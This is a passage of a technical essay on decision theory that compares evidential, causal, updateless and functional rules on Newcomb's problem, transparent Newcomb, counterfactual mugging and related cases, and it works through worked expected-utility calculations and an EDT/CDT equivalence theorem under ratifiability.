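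U(one box) = c · p · $1,000,000 + (1 − c) · $990,000

U(two boxes) = c · (p · $1,000,000 + $1,000) + (1 − c) · $11,000

Because p contributes equally to both lines, it does not affect the comparison. Two-boxing gains $1,000 if the choice is an intervention and loses $979,000 if it is not. It is therefore better only if c · $1,000 exceeds (1 − c) · $979,000, which requires c to be above 979/980, or about 99.9% (own calculation). Stern does the same calculation for a 95% predictor and gets a threshold of 899/900. With p = 0.5, the values are as follows (own calculation).

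| Credence that the choice is an intervention | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 50% | $745,000 | $256,000 |
| 99% | $504,900 | $496,100 |
| 99.9% | $500,490 | $500,510 |
| 100% | $500,000 | $501,000 |

The threshold is so high partly because the stakes are lopsided, but averaging is also less of a compromise than it looks. In the two cases below, it is the same as applying EDT to a population that includes some people whom the predictor cannot read. Suppose that agents who intervene take one box half the time, so that the predictor is right about half of them. If 979 out of 980 agents intervene and the predictor is 99% accurate about the remaining one, it is right 50.05% of the time overall, which is the accuracy at which EDT is indifferent between the two acts. Likewise, a subject who is 10% confident of being one of Stern's ten free agents finds one-boxing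 better by $899,000, the same margin that EDT gives for any 95% predictor (own calculation).

Stern rejects the averaging rule for a different reason, which is that it can include correlations the agent knows to be irrelevant. In his example, a girl called Moriah wants to dye her skin yellowish for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, but Moriah knows that it has no influence on her intention to use the dye. An obsession with Halloween also causes yellowish skin, and it causes children to be ostracised at school. Moriah may have this obsession, and it may be causing her intention, so she cannot be certain that she is intervening. The averaging rule then includes every correlation with yellowish skin, even the one with fatigue.

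Stern's own rule, generalized interventionist decision theory, applies to the intention instead of the act. For each causal hypothesis K about where the intention belongs in the graph, the agent works out the value of intending the act if K is true, and then averages these values:

U(a) = Σ P(K) · V(intending a, K)

Moriah's intention is correlated with being ostracised under some of her hypotheses, but not with fatigue under any of them. Newcomb's problem, as set out here, has a single common cause, so the agent can fail to intervene in only one way. Stern's rule therefore agrees with the averaging rule, and the threshold is still 979/980 (own calculation).

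Suppose a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. The rule implies that if the gene may influence the intention to smoke, a person has some reason to abstain. This implication is unpopular, since almost all causal decision theorists, and many evidential ones, think it rational to smoke.

Stern suggests that people assume by default that they are intervening. An intervener who enjoys smoking does better to smoke whatever the chance of cancer, so nothing leads them to question the assumption. He contrasts this with Andy Egan's case, in which a button kills all psychopaths and only a psychopath would press it. Here even an intervener has to consider how likely they are to be a psychopath, which may draw their attention to what pressing the button would reveal about them. Most philosophers think one should not press it. This explanation is plausible, but a defender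 of smoking could equally take the common reaction as evidence against the rule.

### Schwarz's objection

An interventionist account of CDT should explain why CDT recommends taking both boxes. Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that such an account can do this. He raised three difficulties in an earlier blog post, *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*.

The act may have no error term. Even if the agent's disposition fully determines the act, a predictor can make mistakes because its evidence about the disposition is imperfect. The first row of the table for the intervention node describes this situation. Schwarz points out that robots make decisions, although almost nobody thinks they have free will that could override their causes.

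Even if there is an error term, it may have nothing to do with the agent's decision. Random electromagnetic fluctuations in the muscles could make the agent reach for one box or both, independently of its disposition. These fluctuations are interventions in the technical sense, but the agent does not control them and has no reason to evaluate its options by supposing that they occur.

The third difficulty, which Schwarz credits to Stern, concerns an agent that is uncertain about objective chances. Let I=1 be an intervention to perform some act, and let O=1 be an outcome that the act does not affect. The agent divides its credence equally between two hypotheses. On one, I=1 and O=1 each have a chance of 0.9, and on the other, each has a chance of 0.1. They are independent on both hypotheses. But if the agent supposes that I=1, this is evidence for the first hypothesis, whose probability rises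 from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability of O=1 then rises from 0.5 to

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

So the agent would act on a correlation it knows is spurious, even though it conditions on an intervention. Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, avoids this by adapting Lewis's formula. The agent calculates expected utility within each causal hypothesis and weights the results by its unconditional credences in the hypotheses, which stay at 0.5.

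Schwarz at first thought this change would make interventions unnecessary. If the box is full under one hypothesis and empty under another, two-boxing is $1,000 better under each, whether the agent conditions on the act or intervenes on it. *IDT again*, a later post, withdraws the suggestion after a conversation with Stern. If a causal model gives probability 1 to the box being empty, the prediction makes no difference to that probability, and the standard theory of causal models does not allow an arrow that makes no difference. Keeping the arrow would require quite unorthodox conditional probabilities, so the agent arguably has to use a single hypothesis in which the content is uncertain and the predictor's success rate is known.

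The answer then depends on the error term, which is the target of Schwarz's main objection. The agent should be confident that the predictor has foreseen whatever it decides, so its decision is informative about the prediction. An error term for the act, however, would have to be independent of the prediction. If the decision is not an error term, conditioning on it favours taking one box. Under the interventionist account, the agent should then act on a correlation that causal decision theorists consider irrelevant.

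According to Stern's dissertation, the problem rules out intervention by stipulation if the predictor's accuracy holds for this particular agent. If it holds only for people in general, an individual could be an exception, but this does not help a two-boxer much. If the predictor is right about 99% of all agents, and about half of those who intervene, at most 2% of choices can be interventions (own calculation). An agent with no special information about itself should therefore have a credence of at most 2% that its choice is an intervention, and two-boxing requires a credence above 99.9%.

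### What an interventionist can reply

In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern accepts that the agent should be confident that it is not intervening, and describes how a two-boxer could respond. The two-boxer can argue that only interventions are genuine choices, and that the standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the agent should choose as if it were certain that it is intervening, however unlikely that is, so it takes both boxes whatever the value of c.

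This answers Schwarz, but it means that nearly everyone who faces the boxes is probably not making a genuine choice. Dummett's point also counts against it. An agent that knows it will do what it decides still wants to know what to decide, and telling it that the question arises only in the unlikely case that the predictor cannot read the agent doesn't help much.

The reply also needs an assumption to deal with uncertainty about chances, and Stern considers two. Chance Transparency requires the agent to be certain of its chance of choosing each option. Chance Indifference requires every option to have the same chance, so with two options each has a chance of 0.5 until the agent decides. Under either assumption, a choice cannot be evidence for one hypothesis about the chances over another. In Schwarz's example, if both hypotheses gave I=1 a chance of 0.5, the probability of O=1 would stay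 at 0.5 (own calculation).

Chance Indifference also applies to the pregnant woman's case. The oracle's news would raise the chance that she smokes above 50%, so if the news depends on her choice, she no longer has a genuine choice. Chance Transparency does not imply this, because she could be certain of the new chance.

People usually come to a decision with inclinations from their upbringing, genes and personality, and Chance Indifference seems to imply that they then have no genuine choice. Stern does not claim that Chance Indifference is true. He says that if it is false, its falsity could be the start of a new argument against CDT's recommendations from within the interventionist approach.

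A simpler reply is to drop the requirement that the agent believe it is intervening. As Stern notes, Pearl's P(B | do(A=a)) is not a true conditional probability, so an agent can use it to work out what would happen if something set its act from outside, even when it is certain that nothing will. CDT then recommends taking two boxes at every value of c and needs no error term for the decision. This seems safer for a two-boxer, but it abandons Glymour and Meek's proposal, so the two sides no longer share a formula. The causal decision theorist also has to explain why an agent should be guided by a hypothetical intervention when it expects its act to come about in the ordinary way.

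## How observations enter the network and how certain they must be

In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, nothing the agent sees before choosing bears on the content of the opaque box, so both formulas can omit the observations. If that box is made of glass instead, the agent sees the content before choosing, so the formulas must include the observations and the network needs a node for what the agent sees.

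### Observations as nodes

In the standard construction, an observation is a variable O with an arrow from whatever the agent observes and an arrow to the agent's act. Some networks put a node for the agent's beliefs between the observation and the act. For example, in a network for a driver, arrows could run from the colour of a traffic light to the driver's belief about it, and from that belief to the brake.

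An agent that has seen the value o conditions on O=o before it compares its acts. Conditioning discards every case in which O has some other value, and rescales the probabilities of the remaining cases so that they add up to 1. The observed value then has probability 1:

P(O=o | O=o) = 1

EDT and CDT both include this step. If the node stands for the content of the box, an agent that sees a full box becomes certain that the box is full. Nothing else in the network, including the agent's own act, can then lower that probability.

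One objection to this construction is that it forces an agent to be certain of anything it takes into account. An agent that sees a full glass box might reasonably suspect that the predictor is simulating it and that the real box is empty. Conditioning on the box being full gives that possibility probability zero. This matters because such doubt might change the agent's choice in the next two problems, where EDT and CDT both do badly.

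### A transparent box

MacDermott and colleagues describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box on seeing the million. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) notes that this has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he expects the traveller to pay him once they reach town.

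The mechanised network needs one new arrow, from the content of the box (B) to the act (A):

M_A → M_B → B → A, and M_A → A

Under either rule, an agent that sees a full box values taking one box at $1,000,000 and taking both at $1,001,000. If the box is empty, the values are $0 and $1,000. Observing B removes EDT's reason for one-boxing because it blocks the back-door path from the act to the utility, which runs through B. Agents that follow either rule therefore take both boxes whatever they see.

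The predictor usually foresees this and leaves the box empty. MacDermott and colleagues put the expected winnings of such an agent at $11,000. If the agent could commit in advance to taking one box when it sees the million, it would expect $990,010. Of that, $10 comes from the 1% of cases in which the predictor is wrong and the agent, finding the box empty, takes the $1,000.

The same method gives the values of the other two policies. The predictor fills the box with probability 99% if the policy is to take one box when the box is full, and 1% otherwise (own calculation for the first and third rows).

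| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take one box | $990,000 |
| Take one box | Take both boxes | $990,010 |
| Take both boxes | Take one box | $10,010 |
| Take both boxes | Take both boxes | $11,000 |

The second row is the ex ante optimal policy, which has the highest expected utility before any observation. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, the argument from wealth now applies to EDT as well as CDT. A two-boxer can answer, as before, that an agent that already sees the million gives up $1,000 by leaving the other box and gets nothing in return. Accepting a binding commitment earlier may have been rational, but this agent never made one.

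### The counterfactual mugging

In the counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent knows these rules and learns that the coin landed tails.

In the network, the coin has arrows to the act and the utility. The agent's policy influences both the act and the prediction, and the prediction affects the utility only if the coin lands heads. Conditioning on tails removes every case in which the prediction affects the utility. Paying is then worth −$100 and refusing $0, so EDT and CDT both recommend refusing.

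Before the toss, if the predictor is perfect, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing is worth nothing. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about each policy, paying is worth $4,900 and refusing $50. Paying is the better policy whenever the predictor is more than 50.5% accurate (own calculation).

In transparent Newcomb, an agent with the better policy will probably see the million and take it home. In the counterfactual mugging, an agent that pays has certainly lost $100, and it knows that the coin did not land the way that would have earned it $10,000. Paying is therefore harder to defend, although the calculation before the toss is just as clear.

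### Updateful and updateless rules

MacDermott and colleagues call a rule updateful if it selects an act and conditions on the agent's observation, and updateless if it selects a policy without conditioning on the observation. They combine this distinction with three ways of calculating expected utility to get the six formulas below, where M_A is the agent's policy.

| | Updateful | Updateless |
|---|---|---|
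| Evidential | E[U \| A=a, O=o] | E[U \| M_A=m] |
| Causal | E[U \| do(A=a), O=o] in a physical causal graph | E[U \| do(M_A=m)] in a physical causal graph |
| Functional | E[U \| do(A=a), O=o] in a logical causal graph | E[U \| do(M_A=m)] in a logical causal graph |

Ordinary EDT and CDT are in the first column, and functional decision theory is at the bottom of the second.

An updateless rule must evaluate whole policies and must not condition on the observation. An agent that evaluated policies but still conditioned on seeing a full box would take both boxes, because its policy could no longer affect the content, and one-boxing would be worth $1,000,000 while two-boxing would be worth $1,001,000. MacDermott and colleagues find it hard to construct a reasonable problem in which selecting a policy while conditioning on the observation differs from selecting an act.

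They give these verdicts:

| | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful functional | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional decision theory | One box | One box | Cooperate |

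In one passage, MacDermott and colleagues write that under CDT you should "one-box" in the transparent problem. This must be a slip, because the reason they give is that the act does not affect the contents, which favours taking both boxes. CDT agents also two-box in their table and later discussion.

In the transparent column, all three updateful rules take both boxes and all three updateless rules take one, so the choice between evidence and causation makes no difference there. It does matter in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where the players observe nothing before they act. MacDermott and colleagues add that dropping the observation has no effect in a twin version of any game where each player makes a single choice without observing anything.

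Soares and Fallenstein give a general argument for choosing policies. An agent that selects a policy can always pick the one that responds to each observation as an updateful agent would. The reverse is not true, so they conclude that the agent that selects a policy does better wherever the two methods differ. They measure success before the observation, so their argument doesn't show that an agent does better by paying $100 once it knows that the coin has landed tails.

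An updateful agent may also decide to make itself updateless, and the timing of the prediction then matters. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, a post about updateless decision theory, considers such an agent meeting the counterfactual mugger after the change and learning that the prediction came before it. An agent that originally followed CDT refuses to pay, because the change cannot have caused an earlier prediction. One that originally followed EDT can still find a reason to pay, because the change is evidence of what the predictor foresaw. If the mugger arrives before either agent has changed, becoming updateless then does not justify paying.

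### Setting the observation

Functional decision theory brings in the observation in another way. Yudkowsky and Soares give the observation its own node, OBS, which depends on the prediction. Their agent then intervenes on two things, the output of its decision procedure for the input "full" and the observation itself:

E[V | do(output for "full" = a, OBS = full)]

Here V is the value of the outcome. Setting OBS cuts the arrow from the prediction to the observation, so the observation carries no information about the prediction. The agent reasons that its current thoughts are what its procedure does when it sees a full box. If that procedure outputs "one box", the predictor has probably foreseen this and filled the box.

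With a 99% predictor, this gives $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, the same as for an opaque box (own calculation). The observation determines which response the agent is choosing but does not make the agent certain of the content, so a network can include an observation without giving the observed fact probability 1. The drawback is that the agent calculates as if it could not see inside the box, even when it can see that the box is full.

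MacDermott and colleagues simplify this procedure by having the agent choose its whole policy. They warn that choosing a response to only one observation, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, is not the same as being updateful.

### Predicting an act and predicting a policy

In the transparent problem as defined above, the predictor predicts what the agent would do on seeing a full box. In some other versions, it predicts what the agent will actually do. The prediction then depends on the act, and the act depends on the content of the box, which the prediction determines:

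A → B → A

This is a cycle, so no directed acyclic graph can represent it. The probabilities can also contradict each other. A contrary agent takes one box if the box is empty and both if it is full. Every time it takes one box, the box is empty, so P(full | one box) is 0. But if the predictor is right in 99% of cases for each act, this probability must be 99%. MacDermott and colleagues stress that the contradiction does not depend on causation, because it already arises for the observed frequencies.

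The opposite policy, taking one box if the box is full and both if it is empty, causes a different problem because either prediction then comes true. Even a perfect predictor could fill the box every time, never, or half the time, so its accuracy does not determine how often the box is full (own calculation).

One way out is to forbid troublesome policies. According to MacDermott and colleagues, Meacham does this by stipulating that agents may not follow a policy that would falsify the prediction. They prefer to make the prediction depend on the agent's policy:

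M_A → M_B → B → A, and M_A → A

Nothing in this graph leads back to M_A, so any probabilities for the content given the policy are consistent with any probabilities for the act given the content and the policy. The contrary agent no longer refutes the predictor. It would take both boxes if it saw the million, so the predictor correctly leaves the box empty 99% of the time, and the agent then takes only the empty box and gets nothing. Its expected winnings are $10,010 (third row of the table of policies).

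### An evidential rule that takes one box

Di Lavore and Román (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, reach the opposite conclusion about transparent Newcomb. They write that EDT still takes one box when both boxes are transparent, "with the same reasoning" as in the ordinary problem. They develop a diagrammatic language for random processes that can fail, in which a constraint discards every run that violates it, and use it to calculate what EDT recommends.

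Their program for the ordinary problem contains that reasoning. To evaluate an act, it goes through these steps:

1. Draw an act at random, with equal probabilities.
2. Draw a prediction at random, with equal probabilities.
3. Discard the run unless the prediction matches the act.
4. Discard the run unless the act is the one under evaluation.
5. Rescale the probabilities of the remaining runs and average their payoffs.

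The remaining runs all have a full box if the agent one-boxes and an empty box if the agent two-boxes, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000. I calculated these values myself because Di Lavore and Román use smaller payoffs.

Di Lavore and Román's general method lets the observation influence the agent's act, but it then conditions on the act alone and averages over the rest, so it never discards runs in which the box's content differs from what the agent sees. MacDermott and colleagues also condition on the content, which is why their verdict differs.

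We can add the missing step to the program by discarding every run with an empty box. One-boxing is still worth $1,000,000, but no two-boxing runs remain to average, because step 3 allows only runs in which the prediction is correct. Perfect predictors cause this difficulty more generally. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, some runs with a full box remain for both acts. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000, so this agent, too, takes both boxes (own calculation).

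So Di Lavore and Román give no reason for an updateful evidential agent to take one box. Their rule behaves more like updateless EDT, although it compares acts rather than policies.

### Choosing whether to look

An agent may also be able to choose whether to observe something. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, extend CDT and EDT to agents that alternate between acting and observing. They find two natural versions of EDT, one in which the agent treats only its next act as evidence and one in which it treats its whole future policy as evidence. They prove that the corresponding versions of CDT are the same, because intervening on a later act gives no information about what has already happened.

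In one of their examples, the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. The predictor has an error rate of 1%, the box is full half the time, and looking is free. Everitt and colleagues calculate these values for four of the possible policies:

| | EDT, next act as evidence | EDT, whole policy as evidence | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
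| Look, then take both | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

A CDT agent is indifferent to looking, because it will take both boxes anyway. Both kinds of EDT agent refuse to look. In the middle column, looking and then taking one box has as high a value as any other policy, but the agent would not carry it out, because once it saw the million it would prefer $1,001,000 to $1,000,000.

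The EDT agent would even pay to avoid looking. If it treats only its next act as evidence, it would pay up to $489,000. If it treats its whole policy as evidence, it would pay up to $979,000, because its plan to take both boxes after looking is already evidence that the box is empty (own calculation). Free information normally cannot make a decision worse, so this result is awkward for EDT.

CDT agents can instead pay for a commitment. In another example, the agent is offered a $300,000 contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A CDT agent signs if it gets the offer before the prediction, because the contract makes the predictor expect one-boxing. Signing is worth $700,000, while taking both boxes without a contract is worth $501,000. An EDT agent expects to take one box anyway, so it refuses the contract.

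The two versions of EDT can also lead to different choices. Everitt and colleagues imagine a parasite that makes people want to stroke kittens. An agent can pay a doctor to remove any parasite it has, or skip treatment and perhaps meet a kitten later. If the agent treats its whole policy as evidence, its plan to leave any kitten alone suggests that it has no parasite, so it skips the doctor. If it treats only its next act as evidence, it can't yet count that plan as a sign of health, so it pays for the treatment.

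### How the box looks and what it contains

In transparent Newcomb, the node B has stood both for the content of the box and for what the agent sees. These can come apart, since an empty box might look full because of a mirror, forged banknotes or bad eyesight. So the network should have a separate node, L, for how the box looks to the agent:

M_A → M_B → B → L → A, and M_A → A

The agent now conditions on L=full. It must be certain that the box looks full to it, but it can still doubt that the box is full. With the added node, the objection about certainty therefore applies only to the box's appearance.

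The strength of the visual evidence can be expressed as a likelihood ratio:

λ = P(looks full | is full) / P(looks full | is empty)

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the box is full by λ. If the odds were even and λ is 9, the agent becomes 90% confident that the box is full. If it was already 99% confident, it becomes about 99.9% confident (own calculation).

Di Lavore and Román compare two rules for uncertain evidence that fit this distinction. Under Pearl's rule, the evidence gives a weight to each possible content, as λ does here, and the agent combines these weights with its earlier probabilities. Under Jeffrey's rule, the evidence specifies the new probabilities directly. For example, a glance could make the agent 90% confident of a full box whatever it believed before. The two rules agree when the evidence makes one value certain. The node L follows Pearl's rule. This is convenient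 because the agent's act is also evidence about the content, and λ keeps the two sources of evidence separate.

Suppose that half of agents would take one box on seeing a full-looking box and half would take both. The predictor reads this policy correctly 99% of the time, so before the agent looks, the box is as likely to be full as empty. For EDT, the back-door path from the act through the policy to the content is open again, because the agent no longer knows the content for certain. Given that the box looks full, the odds that it is full are:

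- 99λ to 1 if the agent takes one box
- λ to 99 if the agent takes both boxes

These odds give the following expected utilities under EDT (own calculation).

| Likelihood ratio λ | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (looking gives no information) | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 100 | $999,899 | $503,513 |
| 10,000 | $999,999 | $991,197 |
| 99,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,001 |
| 1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,901 |

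EDT therefore recommends one box unless the box is at least about 99,000 times as likely to look full when it is full as when it is empty. Taking the second box gains $1,000, a thousandth of the million, so the agent should take both only if, given that it does, the chance that the box is empty is less than about one in a thousand. Before the box's appearance is taken into account, the predictor's accuracy makes the odds 99 to 1 that the box is empty if the agent takes both. The appearance must shift those odds to about 1,000 to 1 that the box is full, which requires a factor of about 99 × 1,000, or 99,000.

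If full boxes always look full, EDT takes both boxes only if an empty box would look full less than about once in 99,000 times. A glance through dirty glass would probably not be reliable enough, but opening the box and counting the money might be. A better predictor lowers this limit, to about once in a million times if the predictor is right 99.9% of the time. If the predictor is perfect, EDT takes one box if there is any doubt at all, since taking both would mean that the box was empty despite how it looked (own calculation).

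The usual verdict that EDT takes both transparent boxes depends on treating their contents as certain, or very nearly certain. That assumption is reasonable in a thought experiment that stipulates what the agent sees, but it is less safe when predicting what an evidential agent would do in front of real boxes and a reliable predictor.

Doubt about the content makes no difference to CDT. Intervening on the act cuts the arrows from L and M_A, so taking two boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more than taking one, as in the ordinary problem. With λ at 100, for example, the values are $990,099 for one box and $991,099 for two (own calculation).

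The counterfactual mugging shows the same contrast. Suppose the agent sees tails, but with probability h it has misread the coin, which landed heads. Paying costs the agent $100 either way. With a 99% predictor, EDT recommends paying if h is more than 1/98, or about 1%. CDT recommends refusing whatever the value of h, because paying now cannot influence the prediction (own calculation).

In all these cases, the agent is certain that it is choosing after the prediction. An agent might instead be unsure whether it is the real agent or the predictor's simulation. The box looks full to both, so both can be certain of L, but the simulation's act influences the prediction and therefore what the real box contains. This could give even a CDT agent a reason to take one box. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines whether this uncertainty can lead a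 CDT agent to follow the ex ante optimal policy.

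## When the causal and evidential rules give the same answer

An agent that sees a full glass box takes both boxes under either EDT or CDT, because its act gives no further information about the box's contents. The same can be true of an opaque box if the agent knows enough about what in its own mind causes its act, and then EDT and CDT also agree.

### Observing every parent of the act

The basic result concerns an agent that has observed all the parents of its act A. Let Z stand for those parents and X for all the other variables in the network. If the agent knows that Z=z, and act a has some positive probability given z, then

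P(X=x | A=a, Z=z) = P(X=x | do(A=a), Z=z)

The proof uses the product formula for a Bayesian network. A contributes one factor, P(a | z). Let R(x, z, a) be the product of all the other factors, so that

P(x, z, a) = P(a | z) · R(x, z, a)

To condition on a and z, EDT divides this by its sum over all possible values of X:

P(x | a, z) = P(a | z) · R(x, z, a) / Σ P(a | z) · R(x′, z, a), summed over x′

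The factor P(a | z) does not depend on X, so it is the same in every term and cancels:

P(x | a, z) = R(x, z, a) / Σ R(x′, z, a), summed over x′

Intervening on A removes the factor P(a | z) from the start. Conditioning on z then gives the same fraction, so the probabilities and expected utilities are equal. Further observations rule out the same values of X on both sides, so the argument still holds.

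The result also follows from the paths in the graph. Every back-door path from A begins with an arrow into A from one of its parents, so that parent cannot be a collider on the path, and observing it closes the path. In the garden, cloud is the sprinkler's only parent. On a cloudy day, the grass is wet with probability 97.2% whether someone sees the sprinkler running or switches it on (own calculation).

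So EDT and CDT can disagree only if the act has a parent that the agent has not observed. In the graphs for Newcomb's problem, this parent is the agent's disposition, its policy or the output of its algorithm. *What is causality to an evidential decision theorist* gives a similar account of EDT, in which the agent maximises a conditional expectation given all the inputs to its act, and causality matters to its decision only through the statistical relationships that a causal diagram implies.

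### An agent that learns its type

Suppose that there are two types of agent, in equal numbers. One type takes one box with probability 0.99, and the other with probability 0.01. The predictor reads each agent's type without error and fills the box only for the 0.99 type. (All the figures for this example are own calculations.)

A ← type → B

An agent that does not know its type treats one-boxing as evidence that it is the 0.99 type. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing is worth $11,000, as in the standard problem.

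Now suppose the agent learns its type. If it is the 0.99 type, the box is certainly full, so taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,001,000. If it is the 0.01 type, the values are $0 and $1,000. In either case EDT now recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does, and for the same reason, which is that doing so adds $1,000.

The knowledge has to be very nearly complete. These are the values under EDT for different degrees of confidence:

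| Credence in being the 0.99 type | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $1,000 |
| 0.001% | $989 | $1,000 |
| 1% | $500,000 | $1,102 |
| 50% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 99% | $999,898 | $501,000 |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

An EDT agent that is 99% sure of its type, whichever type that is, still takes one box. EDT recommends taking both boxes only when the agent's chance of being wrong about its type is below about one in 99,000.

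### The tickle defence

Philosophers have used a similar idea to defend EDT since the early 1980s. They wanted EDT to recommend two-boxing, and to recommend smoking when a gene causes both smoking and cancer, without building causation into the rule. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the defence with an agent who feels a tickle exactly when the predictor has put the million in the box. Once the agent has noticed whether the tickle is there, the choice of boxes gives no further information about the money.

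People facing the boxes have no such tickle, but Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent always has a substitute. On his view, a common cause can lead a rational person to an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act seem best. If she knows those beliefs and desires, they screen off the act from the common cause. This knowledge became known as a "metatickle". Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT in its modern form, gave a version that does not mention a common cause. At the start of deliberation the act is evidence about the prediction, but the agent acts on the beliefs and desires it has at the end. Jeffrey held that once the agent knows those, the act gives no further evidence about the prediction.

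In a graph, Eells's assumption is that the agent's beliefs and desires are the only parents of its act. Paul Horwich objected that an agent may know what it believes and wants without knowing how these produce its choice. The unknown mechanism is then another parent, so the choice could still be informative. David Lewis and John Pollock objected that decision theory should also advise people who lack this self-knowledge, or who do not act on their beliefs and desires at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Howard Sobel's complaint that when EDT gives the right recommendation in this way, it does so for the wrong reason.

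### Ratifiability

Jeffrey had another way to bring EDT closer to CDT. He proposed that a rational agent should make only ratifiable decisions, those that remain best once the agent knows it will make them. To test a decision, the agent supposes that it has finally decided on one act, then compares all the available acts using the probabilities it would have after deciding.

Suppose the agent has decided to take one box, and that this decision makes it 99% likely that the box is full. If the act itself gives no further information about the box, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $991,000, so the decision to one-box is not ratifiable. After a decision to take both boxes, one-boxing is worth $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so the decision to two-box is ratifiable (own calculation).

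Jeffrey later conceded that ratifiability does not make EDT agree with CDT in every case. James Joyce argues that the reason for caring about ratifiability is causal, so a rule that relies on it is no longer purely evidential. Joyce has a point, because an agent applying the test separates the decision from the act and considers what another act would lead to while the decision stays fixed, which is close to supposing an intervention.

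Causal decision theorists also use ratifiability. In a case from Gibbard and Harper, a man in Damascus knows that Death, a good predictor, will look for him tonight in either Damascus or Aleppo. Neither staying nor leaving is ratifiable, because deciding on either city gives him reason to think the other would be safer. But if he chooses by tossing a coin that Death cannot predict, both cities are equally dangerous and he has no reason to change his mind. A ratifiable choice may therefore have to be a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each act.

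### The theorem for mixed strategies

Let D be the agent's mixed strategy. In a problem without observations, D is the same thing as the policy M_A. Both rules use the same causal Bayesian network, in which D has an arrow to the act A, and each rule allows more than a minimum probability only for acts with the highest expected utility. The theorem needs three further assumptions:

- Every act has at least the minimum probability ε, a small positive number. EDT needs this because it cannot condition on an act that has no chance of occurring. CDT could do without it.
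- The strategy is ratifiable. When the agent compares its acts, it already knows which mixed strategy it has selected.
- The strategy satisfies mixed-strategy implementability, which means that D is the only parent of A. Other variables may depend on how the randomisation turns out, but only as effects of the act.

Under these assumptions, the strategies that are consistent with EDT are exactly those that are consistent with CDT.

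To prove this, take any strategy d and suppose that the agent knows that D=d. By implementability the agent has then observed every parent of its act, and by the first assumption every act has positive probability. The observed-parents result therefore applies to each act a:

E[U | A=a, D=d] = E[U | do(A=a), D=d]

The two rules rank the acts in the same order, so both allow the same acts to have more than the minimum probability. The strategy d therefore meets EDT's condition exactly when it meets CDT's.

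The theorem allows for several stable strategies, in which case an EDT agent and a CDT agent could settle on different ones. There may also be none. For example, if Death went to Damascus whenever the man's probability of staying there was at least one half, and to Aleppo otherwise, the man would want to change any strategy he knew he had (own example).

In the example with two types, let the minimum probability be 0.01. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever strategy the agent knows it has, so one-boxing can have only the minimum probability. The 0.01 type is therefore the only stable strategy under either rule. Its box is always empty, and it wins an average of $990. The 0.99 type wins an average of $1,000,010 but is not stable, because an agent that knew it was this type would prefer to take both boxes (own calculation). The rules agree here because EDT no longer leads to the winnings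 that were its main advantage. Under the same assumptions, EDT also recommends defecting against a twin.

An agent that compared whole strategies instead of acts would choose to be the 0.99 type. But an agent that already knows its strategy gives every other strategy probability zero, so it cannot condition on having a different one. This makes it hard to combine ratifiability with comparing strategies by conditional probability, but it does not make comparing acts more rational. The updateless rules can compare policies because they evaluate them before the agent knows which one it has.

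### What implementability excludes

The theorem depends on implementability more than it may seem to. Suppose that the predictor foresees how the agent's randomisation will turn out, and is right about the actual act 99% of the time whatever the strategy. The source of randomness now influences both the act and the content of the box, so the act has a second parent. Under EDT, taking one box is then worth $990,000 and taking two is worth $11,000, even for an agent that knows its strategy exactly. The stable strategy is to take one box with probability 0.99 under EDT and 0.01 under CDT (own calculation).

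An evidential decision theorist could therefore object that implementability tacitly relies on causal reasoning. One reply is that an agent learns about causes through experiments, which require choices that nothing else influences. Where implementability fails, a CDT agent might well learn the wrong network and mistake a hidden cause of its act for an effect. This reply isn't very strong, because someone can describe the correct network to the agent, as in the usual statement of Newcomb's problem. Also, few agents decide by choosing probabilities and then randomising, and those that do would need extraordinary trust in their source of randomness.

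### Approximate self-knowledge

Exact knowledge of one's strategy is also a lot to ask. Another version of the theorem requires only that the agent is nearly right. If d* is the agent's true strategy, it gives positive probability to another strategy d only if, for every act a,

|ln d(a) − ln d*(a)| ≤ ε

Here ε measures the agent's error about its own action probabilities. When ε is 0.01, the agent knows each probability to within about 1% of its value.

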